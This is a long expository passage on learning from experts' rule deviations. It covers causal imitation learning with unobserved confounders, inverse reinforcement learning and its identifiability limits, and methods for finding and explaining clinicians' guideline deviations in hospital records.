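In one pair, the first statement was that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators answered "undetermined", because the first statement gives only the lowest price. Another answered "false" and wrote, "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5." A month or more later, that annotator rejected this reason, so the label counted as an error, even though two colleagues had accepted it.

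Annotators stood by 89% of their reasons, and most of their colleagues accepted 83%. By the researchers' definition, 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors. They then tested methods for ranking the labels with errors first, and scored each method by average precision, which is higher when more of the errors are near the top.

| How the labels were ranked | Average precision |
|---|---|
| At random | 14.7% |
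| By the label's average probability during a model's training | 22.8% |
| By GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that saw the reasons | 31.3% |
| By how many of the four annotators chose the label | 40.8% |
| By how many colleagues accepted the reasons | 46.5% |
| By how many chose the label, with ties broken by the model's probabilities | 50.4% |

Improbability alone was a poor guide to error, which counts against detectors that rely on it. Combined with a count of how many people had chosen the label, it identified errors better than even the colleagues' verdicts did. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model might do better.

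This procedure can keep a justified deviation that only one expert ever makes, because the test is the reason for the action, not how common it is. A doctor who withheld the drug because her patient could barely stand would probably still accept that reason a month later, while one who forgot the drug would have no reason to offer. At its best, the procedure would remove the 30 errors and keep the 40 justified deviations, like the perfect filter in the table, which still leaves 40 wrong decisions. There is a gain only if the developer uses the doctors' explanations to add frailty to the model's input.

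Checking reasons is also harder in a hospital. Weber-Genzel's annotators all had the same two statements in front of them, but a colleague who reviews a doctor's reason hasn't seen the patient. People can also stand by a bad reason. A doctor who greatly overestimates the risk of bleeding will probably still do so next month. The procedure took each annotator about 41 hours, which comes to about 20 minutes of work per pair of statements. Busy doctors may not give usable reasons, as the Dutch stroke-prevention trial found.

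*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) has since analysed the same data with a statistical model that estimates how difficult each item is and how annotators consistently differ. Applied to doctors, the model could show that Dr B consistently withholds the drug more often than her colleagues do with similar patients, but not whether she is right to do so.

### When the expert sees more than the learner

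Researchers in robotics know the problem of the 40 patients well, because they often train one program, the teacher, with full information and have another, the student, copy it using only a camera. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, give a condition under which the student can copy the teacher perfectly:

a ⫫ o(teacher) | o(student)

Here a is the teacher's action, and o is what the teacher or student observes. The condition requires that, once we know what the student sees, the rest of what the teacher sees doesn't help us predict what the teacher will do. If it fails, some situations look identical to the student but the teacher treats them differently. The student has to respond to them in the same way, so some mismatch remains however much data it gets.

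A mismatch in actions doesn't always lead to worse results. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) shows when it does, using the example of drone footage of motorway traffic. The footage records each car's speed and position but not the tail lights of the car in front, which drivers also watch. In the simplest version, the driver should accelerate in half of the cases that look the same on film and hold back in the other half, depending on the tail lights. The driver always chooses correctly and scores 1, while a model that reproduces the driver's frequencies accelerates in a random half of these cases and scores 0.5.

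Zhang and colleagues then prove exactly when imitation is guaranteed to match the expert's results. Their test uses a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects, leaving out the arrows that start at the action. Imitation can succeed if some set of recorded facts blocks every remaining path between the action and the outcome, and the model should then base its choices on those facts. If no such set exists, the diagram alone can't guarantee success, though the particular numbers in the data sometimes still make successful imitation possible.

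A ringing telephone may stop a doctor from ordering a drug, but it doesn't otherwise affect the patient's health, so it leaves no path open. Frailty affects both the doctor's decision and the patient's outcome, and the path this opens can't be blocked if nobody logs the frailty. If the 1,000 patients had included no unlogged frailty, only the 30 forgotten prescriptions, a model that copied the frequencies would make about 30 mistakes, the same as the experts. It would still count as successful, because success in this sense means doing as well as the expert.

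Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, extended the condition to tasks with many sequential decisions. The extended condition was impractical for long tasks until Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, approximated it using only a short window of recent steps. In one of their tests, a simulated robot ant walks through a maze in an unrecorded wind. The expert knows which way the ant is facing, but the learner has only a compass that the wind disturbs. A learner that uses the compass learns to associate its readings with the expert's turns, and walks into walls when the wind changes. Tagor and colleagues' methods ignore the compass and reach about 90% of the expert's success rate on average across the tests, while methods that use all the available information almost always fail.

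Adding more columns from the log can therefore make a copier worse. Frail patients might have longer appointments, for example, so a model could learn to withhold the drug after a long appointment. That would work until the clinic changed its booking system. A developer needs a causal diagram to know which columns to leave out. Tagor and colleagues had one because they built the mazes.

### Working out the hidden fact over time

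Sometimes the hidden fact becomes visible later, as when a patient whose frailty nobody recorded falls, loses weight or asks for a walking frame. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues studied tasks like this, in which a learner with access to the history could eventually behave like the expert.

The simplest task has five levers, one of which is correct. The expert knows which one, while the learner gets only unreliable feedback after each pull. A learner trained purely by copying picks a lever at random and may then keep pulling it forever. In the demonstrations, an earlier pull was good evidence of the correct lever because the expert had chosen it, and the learner treats its own first guess as the same kind of evidence. In the bad cases, it did no better than chance after 2,000 pulls, despite the feedback against its choice.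 Learners that practised the task themselves, and so faced the results of their own choices, came to match the expert whenever the feedback contained any information.

A model that prescribes drugs could make the same mistake. In the training log, an existing prescription suggests that a doctor has seen the patient and found him fit enough for the drug. Once the model writes the prescriptions, an existing one no longer suggests this, but the model will still treat its own first order as a reason to renew.

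Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, make more use of the history without letting the learner practise. They separate what only the expert knows from disturbances that nobody sees. For instance, airline staff set profit margins knowing about holidays and events that the data omit, but the final price also depends on changes in operating costs that the staff don't yet know about. If such disturbances simply add to the price and fade after a known time, the method can use older history to remove them. The learner then aims for the expert's average action, given everything it has seen so far.

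That average makes sense for a ticket price. But averaging the drug decisions for patients without logged frailty would mean withholding 7.2% of the drug from each of them, which no doctor would do.

### Choosing which mistakes to make

If a model has to make some mistakes, the developer can try to choose the less harmful ones. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) calls a learner misspecified if it can't reproduce the expert's behaviour everywhere. The paper's bound on how far such a learner falls short of the expert has two parts. The first shrinks with more demonstrations. The second depends on how closely the learner can match the expert's behaviour, and neither more data nor a better algorithm reduces it.

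They conclude that the learner should aim for the best policy it can carry out, which may not be the one closest to the expert's. It has to practise to find out which of its mistakes are serious, and it should practise from situations it can reach by itself. For example, being able to finish a backflip from halfway through is no use to a robot that can't get halfway.

Mammadov and colleagues give a small example of how much the teacher's and student's policies can differ. The teacher sees every square around it and walks straight to its goal. The student sees only the three squares in front, so it needs to turn and look around, which the teacher never does. They solve this by limiting the teacher, during its training, to information that the student can also get from its own view.

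A developer can't retrain doctors to ignore what they see, but could collect demonstrations from doctors who work from the chart alone. These doctors would probably ask whether a patient can walk unaided before prescribing. The original log may never include that question, because the doctors at the bedside could see the answer. In that case, a model trained on the log would not learn to ask it.

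When there is nobody to ask, the best policy for the 970 patients without logged frailty depends on how much harm each mistake does. Treating all of them harms the 40 who are frail, and treating none of them deprives the other 930 of a drug they need. If the drug harms a frail patient more than about 23 times as much as going without it harms one of the others, the model should withhold it from the whole group, even though the experts treated 93% of them. A model could learn that ratio by trial and error in a simulator, but no hospital would let it experiment on patients, and it can't learn the ratio from the log, which records only what the doctors did.

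## Inferring an expert's aims from actions alone

A log may show how harmful the doctors thought each mistake would be, even though it doesn't record the actual harm. Suppose an anticoagulant prevents 3 strokes and causes 2 serious bleeds for every 100 fit patients, and prevents 3 strokes but causes 4 serious bleeds for every 100 frail patients. If a doctor knows these figures and treats the fit patients but not the frail ones, she must think that a bleed is between 0.75 and 1.5 times as bad as a stroke.

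Researchers call this kind of reasoning inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program starts with a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and learns by trial and error to earn a high total score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make it sensible. A typical program starts with a candidate reward function, computes how someone trying to score highly on it would act, compares that with the recorded actions and adjusts the function.

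Aims carry over to new situations better than copied actions do. If a new drug prevented 5 strokes and caused 3 bleeds, a model that had learned the doctor's aims would prescribe it, because even if each bleed is 1.5 times as bad as a stroke, 3 bleeds are less bad than 5 strokes. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) say the largest published application they know of is in Google Maps. It used 110 million trips to learn how travellers weigh things like traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

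But the doctor's choices reveal her aims only if the developer knows what she believed. If she overestimates the danger, as doctors in the 2003 survey did, and thinks the drug causes ten times as many bleeds as it does, the same choices imply that she considers a bleed only 0.075 to 0.15 times as bad as a stroke. A model with her aims and the correct figures would treat the frail patients too.

### The noisy-choice model

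Experts also make mistakes, so most methods don't assume that they always take the best action. The usual model makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × its value):

P(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / sum of exp(β × Q(s, b)) over every available action b

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, including the rewards the expert can expect later. β measures how reliably she picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best action.

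If the expert can only follow the rule or deviate, and following it is worth 1 more than deviating, she deviates by mistake with probability 1 / (1 + exp(β)).

| β | Probability of deviating by mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 26.9% |
| 2 | 11.9% |
| 5 | 0.7% |

An expert with β = 1 would also deviate in 11.9% of cases if following the rule were worth 2 more than deviating, because the deviation rate depends only on the product of β and the difference in value. We therefore can't tell from a log whether the expert was careless about an important rule or careful about a minor one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β requires calibrating it against a known reward function.

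By picking β, a developer partly decides whether to filter out deviations or keep them. At β = 10, the probability of deviating by mistake is 0.0045%, so a program that finds even a few deviations will infer that the expert had aims that justified them. At a low β, the program treats most deviations as noise. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found in simulations that setting β too high did more damage than setting it too low, because the program then overfitted to people's mistakes.

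β doesn't have to be the same for every decision. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies it when learning from people's preferences between two outputs of a model, so that judgements likely to be biased count for less. A developer could similarly lower β for decisions made at the end of a night shift. She would need some reason from outside the log to think that those decisions were worse.

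### Two experts with the same record

Suppose an expert with β = 2 handles 1,000 cases in which following the rule is always worth 1 more than deviating. She deviates in about 119 of them, and every deviation is an error. Another expert never makes a mistake, but in 119 of his 1,000 cases he learns an unrecorded fact that makes deviating worth 1 more than following the rule, so he deviates. If those facts are unrelated to anything in the log, the two records look the same.

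A model that always follows the rule would correct all 119 of her errors but get 119 of his cases wrong. Many mixtures of errors and justified deviations could also produce the same record, so the share of deviations that were justified could be anything from none to all.

Looking at cases where more is at stake may not help the developer separate the two experts, because both would deviate less often in them. If following the rule is worth 3 more than breaking it, an expert with β = 2 deviates by mistake in only 0.25% of cases. A faultless expert would also deviate less, because a hidden reason has to be stronger to outweigh a larger benefit.

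The two explanations can lead to the same formula. Rawat and Rust explain that economists who study choice usually assume that people always pick the best option, and that their choices look random only because the researcher can't see everything they saw. If the hidden considerations follow a particular bell-like distribution, the probability of each choice matches the noisy-choice model. 1/β then measures how much the hidden considerations vary, not how careless people are.

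Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that the explanation we prefer depends on whether we trust the data collection or the doctors more.

Researchers often decide whether to treat experts' deviations as errors before they look at the data. According to *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), earlier work on learning treatments from hospital records counted departures from the learned policy or from the consensus as clinicians' errors. That paper instead uses clinicians' overrides to correct an AI system's recommendations. Either approach may suit a particular hospital, but researchers can't confirm its starting assumption from the log of actions.

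### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function, which contains her goals, and a planner, which turns those goals into actions and contains all her biases and failings. An observer sees only her behaviour and must infer both from it.

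Without further assumptions, any goal is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always some planner that would turn the goal into those actions. A doctor who usually prescribes the right drug might be competently trying to save her patients or incompetently trying to kill them. An assistant that tries to serve her goals could therefore do great harm. Whatever policy it follows, there is a possible goal for which it falls short of the best policy by at least half as much as the worst policy could.

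Scientists usually deal with competing explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Running a full explanation of the doctor's behaviour reproduces that behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. With a few extra lines, that program can be turned into an absurd explanation:

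- She has no goals and just happens to act this way.
- Her only goal is to act exactly this way, and she pursues it perfectly.
- Her only goal is to avoid acting this way, and she always does the opposite of what she wants.

These explanations are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing both the goals and the planner in a sensible explanation also adds very little length, so simplicity barely distinguishes a doctor who wants to save her patients from one who wants to kill them but always chooses the opposite of what would achieve that.

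The proof assumes that the observer knows the person's behaviour and surroundings completely, so more observations of the same kind wouldn't help. It also assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as reversing a goal take only a short program. Without that assumption, someone could design a language in which the preferred explanation could be written as a single character.

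Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify many biases and the strength of each. People from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and the same person gives different answers when the questions come in a different order. Nobody has yet found a simple procedure for separating goals from biases, despite a very long search.

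A critic could reply that this would also count against physics. A "law" that lists everything that ever happens is hardly longer than the list, yet physicists still do well by looking for simple laws. Similarly, a sensible account of a doctor's goals and biases might be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate her behaviour. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer, because they add a few lines to that account. This is a fair objection to the unproved part of the argument, but it makes the correct explanation only a few lines shorter than its reverse, and a different programming language could change which is shorter.

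Another objection is that people judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others want and how they go wrong. A developer can use them too. She knows that few doctors want to kill their patients, so she can rule out the reversed explanation.

This doesn't settle whether a particular deviation was justified. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees every situation as the person does, whereas a developer with a log also lacks some of the facts. Even if she knows that both experts in the example wanted the best for their patients, she can't tell which of them made the errors.

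### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model of human behaviour will never be completely accurate, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to a small or a large error in the goals inferred from it.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) found that, in simulations where certain conditions probably held, small errors in the model of the person didn't lead to large errors in the inferred goals. However, Skalse and Abate cite research in which mistakes about the options a person was choosing between were sometimes catastrophic. Such mistakes could easily happen with a log of deviations. A doctor who doesn't prescribe a drug may never have heard of it, but a program that assumes she considered it will infer that she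 thinks it does more harm than good.

A model can fit an expert's behaviour well even if its assumptions are wrong. Rawat and Rust point out that a reward function can fit perfectly by giving higher scores to the actions the expert took more often. This is much like the absurd explanation that her only goal is to act as she does. Economists often rule out such a reward function by fixing the reward for one action in advance, such as setting the reward for doing nothing to zero. If that value is wrong, the model still fits perfectly, but its predictions may fail when conditions change.

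### Information that separates aims from mistakes

A developer can infer experts' aims more accurately if she knows what kind of mistake they make. If a doctor overestimates bleeding tenfold, for example, she can allow for that. Actions with a known bias can even reveal more about a person's aims than perfectly rational ones would. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person keeps away from a hole whatever rewards lie beyond it, so her path doesn't show which reward she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the one she wants more.

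When nobody knows the bias in advance, a program can try to learn it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) simulated people with five kinds of bias. Learning how these people made choices worked better overall than assuming they chose perfectly or followed the noisy-choice model. Skalse and Abate add that the method has significant practical difficulties.

If the developer already knows the goal, she can infer the expert's beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed the server wanted to win the game. With some further assumptions, they could use the direction of the serves to infer how the players thought each kind of serve affected their chances. Few jobs have such a clear goal, though a delivery company might know fairly well what it wants from its drivers.

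Changing what the expert can see gives more direct evidence about private information. Suppose doctors deviate in 11.9% of 1,000 cases at the bedside but in only 4% when they decide the same cases from the chart alone. If they make errors at the same rate in both settings, something they saw or heard at the bedside probably accounts for about 79 of the 119 deviations. What they saw or heard could still have been a bad reason to deviate, such as a patient's accent. Doctors might also follow the rule more closely when they can't see the patient.

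Changing the available options can also help. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (2018) gives conditions under which an analyst can use such changes to recover the pattern of a person's private information and to detect biased beliefs. One condition is that the person's private information doesn't depend on her options. A shortage of one drug might meet this condition, because it changes what doctors can prescribe without changing who is ill. According to *Identification in discrete choice models with imperfect information* (2019), even a developer who assumes nothing about what people knew can answer some questions, such as how their choices would respond to a change in the recorded facts.

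Watching the same expert in different settings may also reveal her aims. Suppose one doctor wants to prevent strokes and another just wants good blood pressure readings. They will prescribe the same drugs as long as every drug that lowers blood pressure also prevents strokes. They would choose differently if a drug improved the readings without preventing strokes. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that we can identify a reward function, except for a constant that doesn't affect choices, by observing behavior in two sufficiently different environments. But the proof assumes we know how the person turns goals into actions, and Armstrong and Mindermann warn that even many environments may not be enough if we don't.

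Outcomes could distinguish an expert who breaks the rule by mistake from one who has hidden reasons, because the first expert's patients would have done better under the rule and the second's would have done worse. But the developer never sees what would have happened under the rule, so she needs a trial or an imperfect substitute.

### What the methods found in hospital records

Researchers have built several methods for clinical logs, where nobody can safely experiment. Each makes a different assumption to get round the ambiguity.

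*Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Bica, Hüyük and colleagues, 2020) uses counterfactual inverse reinforcement learning to describe doctors' aims as weights on the likely effects of treatment.

1. Train a model to predict, from a patient's history, what would happen next under each possible treatment.
2. Guess how much weight doctors give to each predicted effect, such as a smaller tumour or worse side effects, and find the treatment policy that best serves those weights.
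3. Compare the effects that policy would have over time with those of the doctors' own decisions, adjust the weights and repeat.

They first tested the method on simulated cancer patients, where they knew the doctor's true priorities. The simulated doctor gave a weight of 0.3 to tumour size and 0.7 to side effects. The method recovered this preference for gentler treatment more reliably than the alternatives, and its policy matched 81.8% of the doctor's decisions.

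Bica and colleagues then applied the method to 6,631 intensive-care patients who had received antibiotics. Lowering the patient's temperature got the largest weight, followed by the white blood cell count. That agrees with medical guidelines, since fever and a high count can both be signs of serious infection. The learned policy matched 83.4% of the doctors' actions, compared with 77.5% for the best alternative.

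This is a plausible summary of what doctors in general were trying to do, but it reveals little about their deviations. The method predicts the effects of treatments by assuming that the records contain every fact that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, so it can't account for deviations based on private information.

Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) accept in *Inverse Decision Modeling* that nobody can infer goals and failings together without assumptions. They therefore specify what the doctor ought to want, instead of inferring it, and measure how her behaviour differs from that ideal.

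Knowing an expert's goal in advance can help identify the expert's bias. In one simulation, two doctors diagnose patients after two positive tests, when an ideal doctor would wait for a third. One reads too much into each test. The other reads the tests correctly but needs too little evidence before deciding. The true ratio of the penalty for a wrong diagnosis to the benefit of a right one was 3.6, but ordinary inverse reinforcement learning estimated it at 2.7 for one doctor and 2.6 for the other, making both look as if they simply cared less about mistakes. The new method could tell the two biases apart because it was given the goal.

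Jarrett and colleagues also studied when clinicians ordered brain scans for 1,737 people in a study of Alzheimer's disease. They estimated how optimistic the clinicians seemed about how the disease and the tests behave. On a scale where 0 is neutral, the estimate was about 0.26 for all patients, but below 0.002 for women, for patients over 75 and for those with a gene that raises the risk of Alzheimer's. They note that this fits medical knowledge about who is at risk.

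But these figures depend on a goal the researchers chose, in which a scan subtracted 1 point and reaching 90% certainty about the patient's condition added 2.5. A clinician who skipped a scan because the patient had a pacemaker might look biased under that goal. Jarrett and colleagues claim only to describe how clinicians appeared to behave when judged by a chosen standard, not what the clinicians were thinking.

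Benac and colleagues assume the opposite, that the experts were nearly always right, and ask how much information must be missing from the log. Their method first learns a reward function through ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, then keeps it fixed and adds the smallest adjustments for each patient that make the doctors' actions look sensible. In simulated navigation tasks, the average adjustment was 1.1 or 1.2 when the log lacked one yes-or-no fact and 2.7 when it lacked two.

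They also applied it to the treatment of low blood pressure in intensive care.

| What the method could see | Actions matched before adjustment | Actions matched after adjustment | Average adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |
| Time and facts of little predictive value | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| All recorded facts | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |

Adding unhelpful facts hardly changed the adjustment, while adding useful ones cut it by more than half, so it seems to measure how much relevant information the method lacks. The improvement in matching is less impressive, because the method fits each patient's adjustment to the same decisions it then has to match.

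The remaining 5.63 could reflect things the doctors saw at the bedside or their inconsistency. The method would give the same estimate of missing information for the two experts with 119 deviations each, although one of them had no hidden reasons.

The method can also show where the unexplained decisions are. In a simulation of cancer treatment where time was the only input, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning did badly around months 3, 9 and 22, and the method's largest adjustments fell near those months. A developer could use these adjustments to choose which decisions to ask the experts about, or where to search their notes. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) already uses written accounts of care to learn the goals of treatment.

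## Recovering reasons from records and from the experts

A developer can't tell from an expert's actions alone whether she deviated by mistake or for a good reason, so he has to check her notes or ask her. Either way, he first needs a list of deviations, and only software can compile one from a log with millions of events.

### Finding deviations in a log

Guideline committees write for doctors, so a programmer has to translate their text into a form a computer can check. *Data-Driven Guideline Adherence in Data Representation and Compliance Measurement* (Hoang, Donnelly and colleagues, 2026) reviews 24 studies of such translations, 14 of which also measured how closely real care followed the guideline.

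The most common method splits a guideline into rules, each with an event, a condition and an action. For the 76-year-old man, the event is a clinic visit, the condition is atrial fibrillation with a stroke score of at least two, and the action is an order for an anticoagulant. The software reports a deviation wherever it finds the event and the condition without the action. Somebody has to set a deadline for the action, because the records contain no entry for an order that was never placed. A doctor who waits a month for her patient to come off ibuprofen has deviated if the deadline is a week, but not if it is three months.

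Many guidelines prescribe a sequence of steps. The programmer draws the steps as a flow chart, marking which can happen together and which are alternatives. Process mining software then reconstructs each patient's care from the time-stamped log. Conformance checking compares that care with the chart by searching for the alignment between them that needs the fewest corrections.

Suppose the chart prescribes a diagnosis, a kidney test, an anticoagulant and a follow-up visit, in that order, but the log has the anticoagulant before the kidney test. The program can match everything except the test, which it reports as missing before the drug and added after it. It can also match everything except the drug. Both options take two corrections, so the program can detect that something happened out of order, but it can't determine whether the test was late or the drug was early.

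Some studies weight deviations by severity. One index in the review combines added steps, missing steps, wrong order, wrong duration and missing documentation, and gives missing documentation the least weight. But a forgotten anticoagulant and one a doctor withheld for a good reason are both missing steps, so they get the same penalty. Hoang and colleagues found that most of the methods ignored the patient's other illnesses and the clinician's intent, which left the difference between warranted and unwarranted deviations "largely unresolved".

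The list of deviations may also be wrong. Guidelines are full of ambiguous wording and unstated assumptions, and doctors often can't read the code well enough to check whether it matches the guidelines. Records are incomplete too, which is why the software in Kmetik's study wrongly reported so many failures.

### Reading the notes

Doctors usually put their reasons in free text, if they record them at all. Sarraju, Coquet and colleagues (2022), in *Using deep learning-based natural language processing to identify reasons for statin nonuse*, searched for such reasons in the records of 56,530 Stanford patients with artery disease caused by fatty deposits. Guidelines strongly recommend statins, which lower cholesterol, for these patients, but 21,508 (38%) had neither a statin prescription nor a listed statin allergy.

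For 82% of those 21,508 patients, the doctors' notes up to a month after the diagnosis did not mention statins, which left 3,929. The researchers read the notes of 1,742 of them and found that 43% were in fact taking a statin, perhaps on a prescription from elsewhere. A developer who relied on the prescription list would have counted each of these patients' cases as a deviation.

The researchers used the notes they had read to train Clinical BERT, a language model already trained on hospital notes. They measured its accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.94 at telling whether a patient was taking a statin and 0.88 at identifying why, if the patient was not. Despite the second score, about three in ten of the reasons it assigned to the test patients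 were wrong.

Of the 3,929 patients, the model classified 2,395 as not taking a statin. It found no specific reason for 42% of them, whose notes had phrases like "discuss statin next visit". The other 1,384 had a specific reason, and they make up about 7% of the roughly 20,000 patients who seem to have gone untreated.

Even a clear reason may not justify the deviation. In 274 cases, doctors held off on prescribing a statin because the patient's cholesterol looked acceptable or because they wanted to test it first. The guidelines recommend a statin for these patients whatever their cholesterol, so Sarraju and colleagues class these decisions as departures. A developer can use such a note to identify a probable error.

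Newer language models seem to read notes more accurately. In February 2026, Vanderbilt Health described a system that searched a month of its notes, 197,761 in all, for patients who couldn't take statins or had turned them down. A rule-based filter and then the language model GPT-4o discard irrelevant notes, and GPT-4o sorts the rest by reason. Vanderbilt reports F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall with both missed cases and false alarms. The system scored 99 for patients who had reacted badly to statins, 86 for those who had put off or declined them, and 81 for those with a medical condition that ruled them out.

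It found bad reactions in the notes of 6.4% of adult patients. The denominator includes adults who don't need a statin, so the figure doesn't show how many untreated patients had a reason on file.

In *Extracting and Classifying Drug Discontinuations From Estonian Electronic Health Records*, Šuvalov, Umov and colleagues (2026) used pharmacy purchases to check that patients had stopped a drug. In a 10% sample of Estonia's population, they identified people who had bought a diabetes drug or a statin and then bought no more of it for a year. They ran a language model, Llama 3.1, on their own computers to search the notes from that year for a reason.

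The model found the drug together with a reason in 2.6% of the notes for diabetes drugs and 0.9% of those for statins. Many patients had several notes, so the share of patients with a reason was higher, at about 9% for diabetes drugs and 2.5% for statins. The model probably missed little. A medical expert read 200 notes in which it had found nothing and found only three reasons for stopping a drug, none of which concerned the right drug. In a check of 200 reasons the model found, at least 95% were correct for each type of drug.

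The model was worse at identifying who had made the decision, with F1 scores of 78 for diabetes drugs and 64 for statins. Estonian doctors often write notes like "statins - stopped", without saying who stopped them. A developer needs to know this, because when a patient stops on his own, there is no doctor's decision to learn from. The researchers also counted a bad experience with the drug as the reason for stopping, even when the record didn't say so, so they could have misclassified a patient who got diarrhoea from the tablets but stopped because of the price.

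Better software can't recover reasons that nobody wrote down, and a missing reason doesn't prove that a deviation was an error. Suppose 50 of 100 deviations are justified, and doctors write down a reason for 10 of those and for none of the errors. Of the 90 deviations without a recorded reason, 40 are justified. A developer who labelled all 90 as errors would discard four fifths of the justified deviations.

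### Asking when the deviation happens

A developer could instead have the computer prompt experts for a reason whenever they depart from the rule. In the Dutch stroke-prevention trial, this produced one usable explanation. Other systems offer a menu of reasons, which produces many more answers but not much more information.

Two hospitals in Riyadh required doctors to pick a reason from a menu each time they overrode a medication alert. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, counted 4.2 million overrides in two and a half years. Doctors picked the option for giving no reason in 37.7% of them, and in another 43% they picked "physician approved override", which only repeats that a doctor overrode the alert. They typed their own entries 13,461 times, and 68% of those were nonsense such as "CCCC".

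Yet two pharmacists judged 79% of a sample of 307 overrides appropriate, so many of the doctors who gave no reason may well have had one.

Override menus can also record what a doctor plans to do next instead of why she overrode the alert. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) covers 1,243 alerts about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode about 60% of them, and the most common menu choices were to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. A doctor who chooses "will review chart" hasn't yet decided against the advice, so a developer shouldn't treat her override as an expert judgement that the advice was wrong.

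Free-text comments are more informative but come from an unrepresentative minority. In *When Nudges Don't Budge*, Viswanadham, Belli and colleagues (2025) studied alerts at a New York health system that urged doctors to cut back on diabetes drugs for older patients. The alerts appeared 67,412 times and drew 779 comments (1.15%). In 308 comments, the doctor disagreed with the guideline, usually because the patient seemed well and had no symptoms of low blood sugar. In another 125, the doctor said that a colleague was responsible for the patient's diabetes. Female clinicians were less likely to comment, so a dataset of explained deviations would underrepresent their decisions.

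Prompts also take time. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) cites a health system where 53,106 pop-up alerts a month took up about 71 hours of staff time, or roughly five seconds per alert. That is enough time to click a button but not to explain a decision. In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* (2023), staff spent an average of 53 seconds per visit completing a prompt about smoking and 52 seconds postponing it. At a minute each, writing 10,000 reasons would take about 170 hours. A panel would need much longer to review the same deviations, but the time spent writing reasons comes out of appointments with patients.

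### Asking about fewer cases in more depth

Researchers who want fuller answers usually use one of two methods. In a think-aloud protocol, the expert says whatever she is thinking while she works on a case. In a critical-incident interview, she goes back over one real case, and the interviewer asks what she noticed at each point, what she expected to happen and what else she considered. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter used such interviews to get neonatal nurses to describe signs of infection that were missing from the textbooks.

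An advantage of thinking aloud is that the expert doesn't yet know the outcome. But a doctor can hardly do it in front of a patient, so researchers often give her a written case, which contains only what its author put in. An interview about a real patient can bring out what the doctor knew but didn't record, such as the patient's ibuprofen habit, though by then she may have forgotten some of it or learned how the patient fared.

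For *Reasons of general practitioners for not prescribing lipid-lowering medication*, Ab, Denig and colleagues (2009) interviewed Dutch doctors about real diabetic patients who had not received the drugs a guideline recommended. The doctors attributed some of their reasons to the patient and others to themselves. They conducted only seven interviews, enough to discover kinds of reasons but not to estimate how common each one is.

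At an hour per case, interviews about 10,000 deviations would take 10,000 hours. A developer could decide whether to filter deviations out or keep them from a much smaller sample. With accurate accounts of 200 deviations picked at random, he could estimate the share that were justified to within about seven percentage points, but he still couldn't label the other 9,800. The error rate of either method is also hard to measure, because there is rarely an independent record of the true reason to compare the answers with.

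### When the stated reason isn't the real one

If an expert comes up with a reason afterwards and it played no part in her decision, it is a rationalisation, even if she sincerely believes it.

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one of their studies, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No shopper mentioned the position of the stockings, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

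Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's explanations of their own behaviour often matched the guesses of outsiders who had only read about the situation. They concluded that people explain themselves with the same everyday theories they apply to others.

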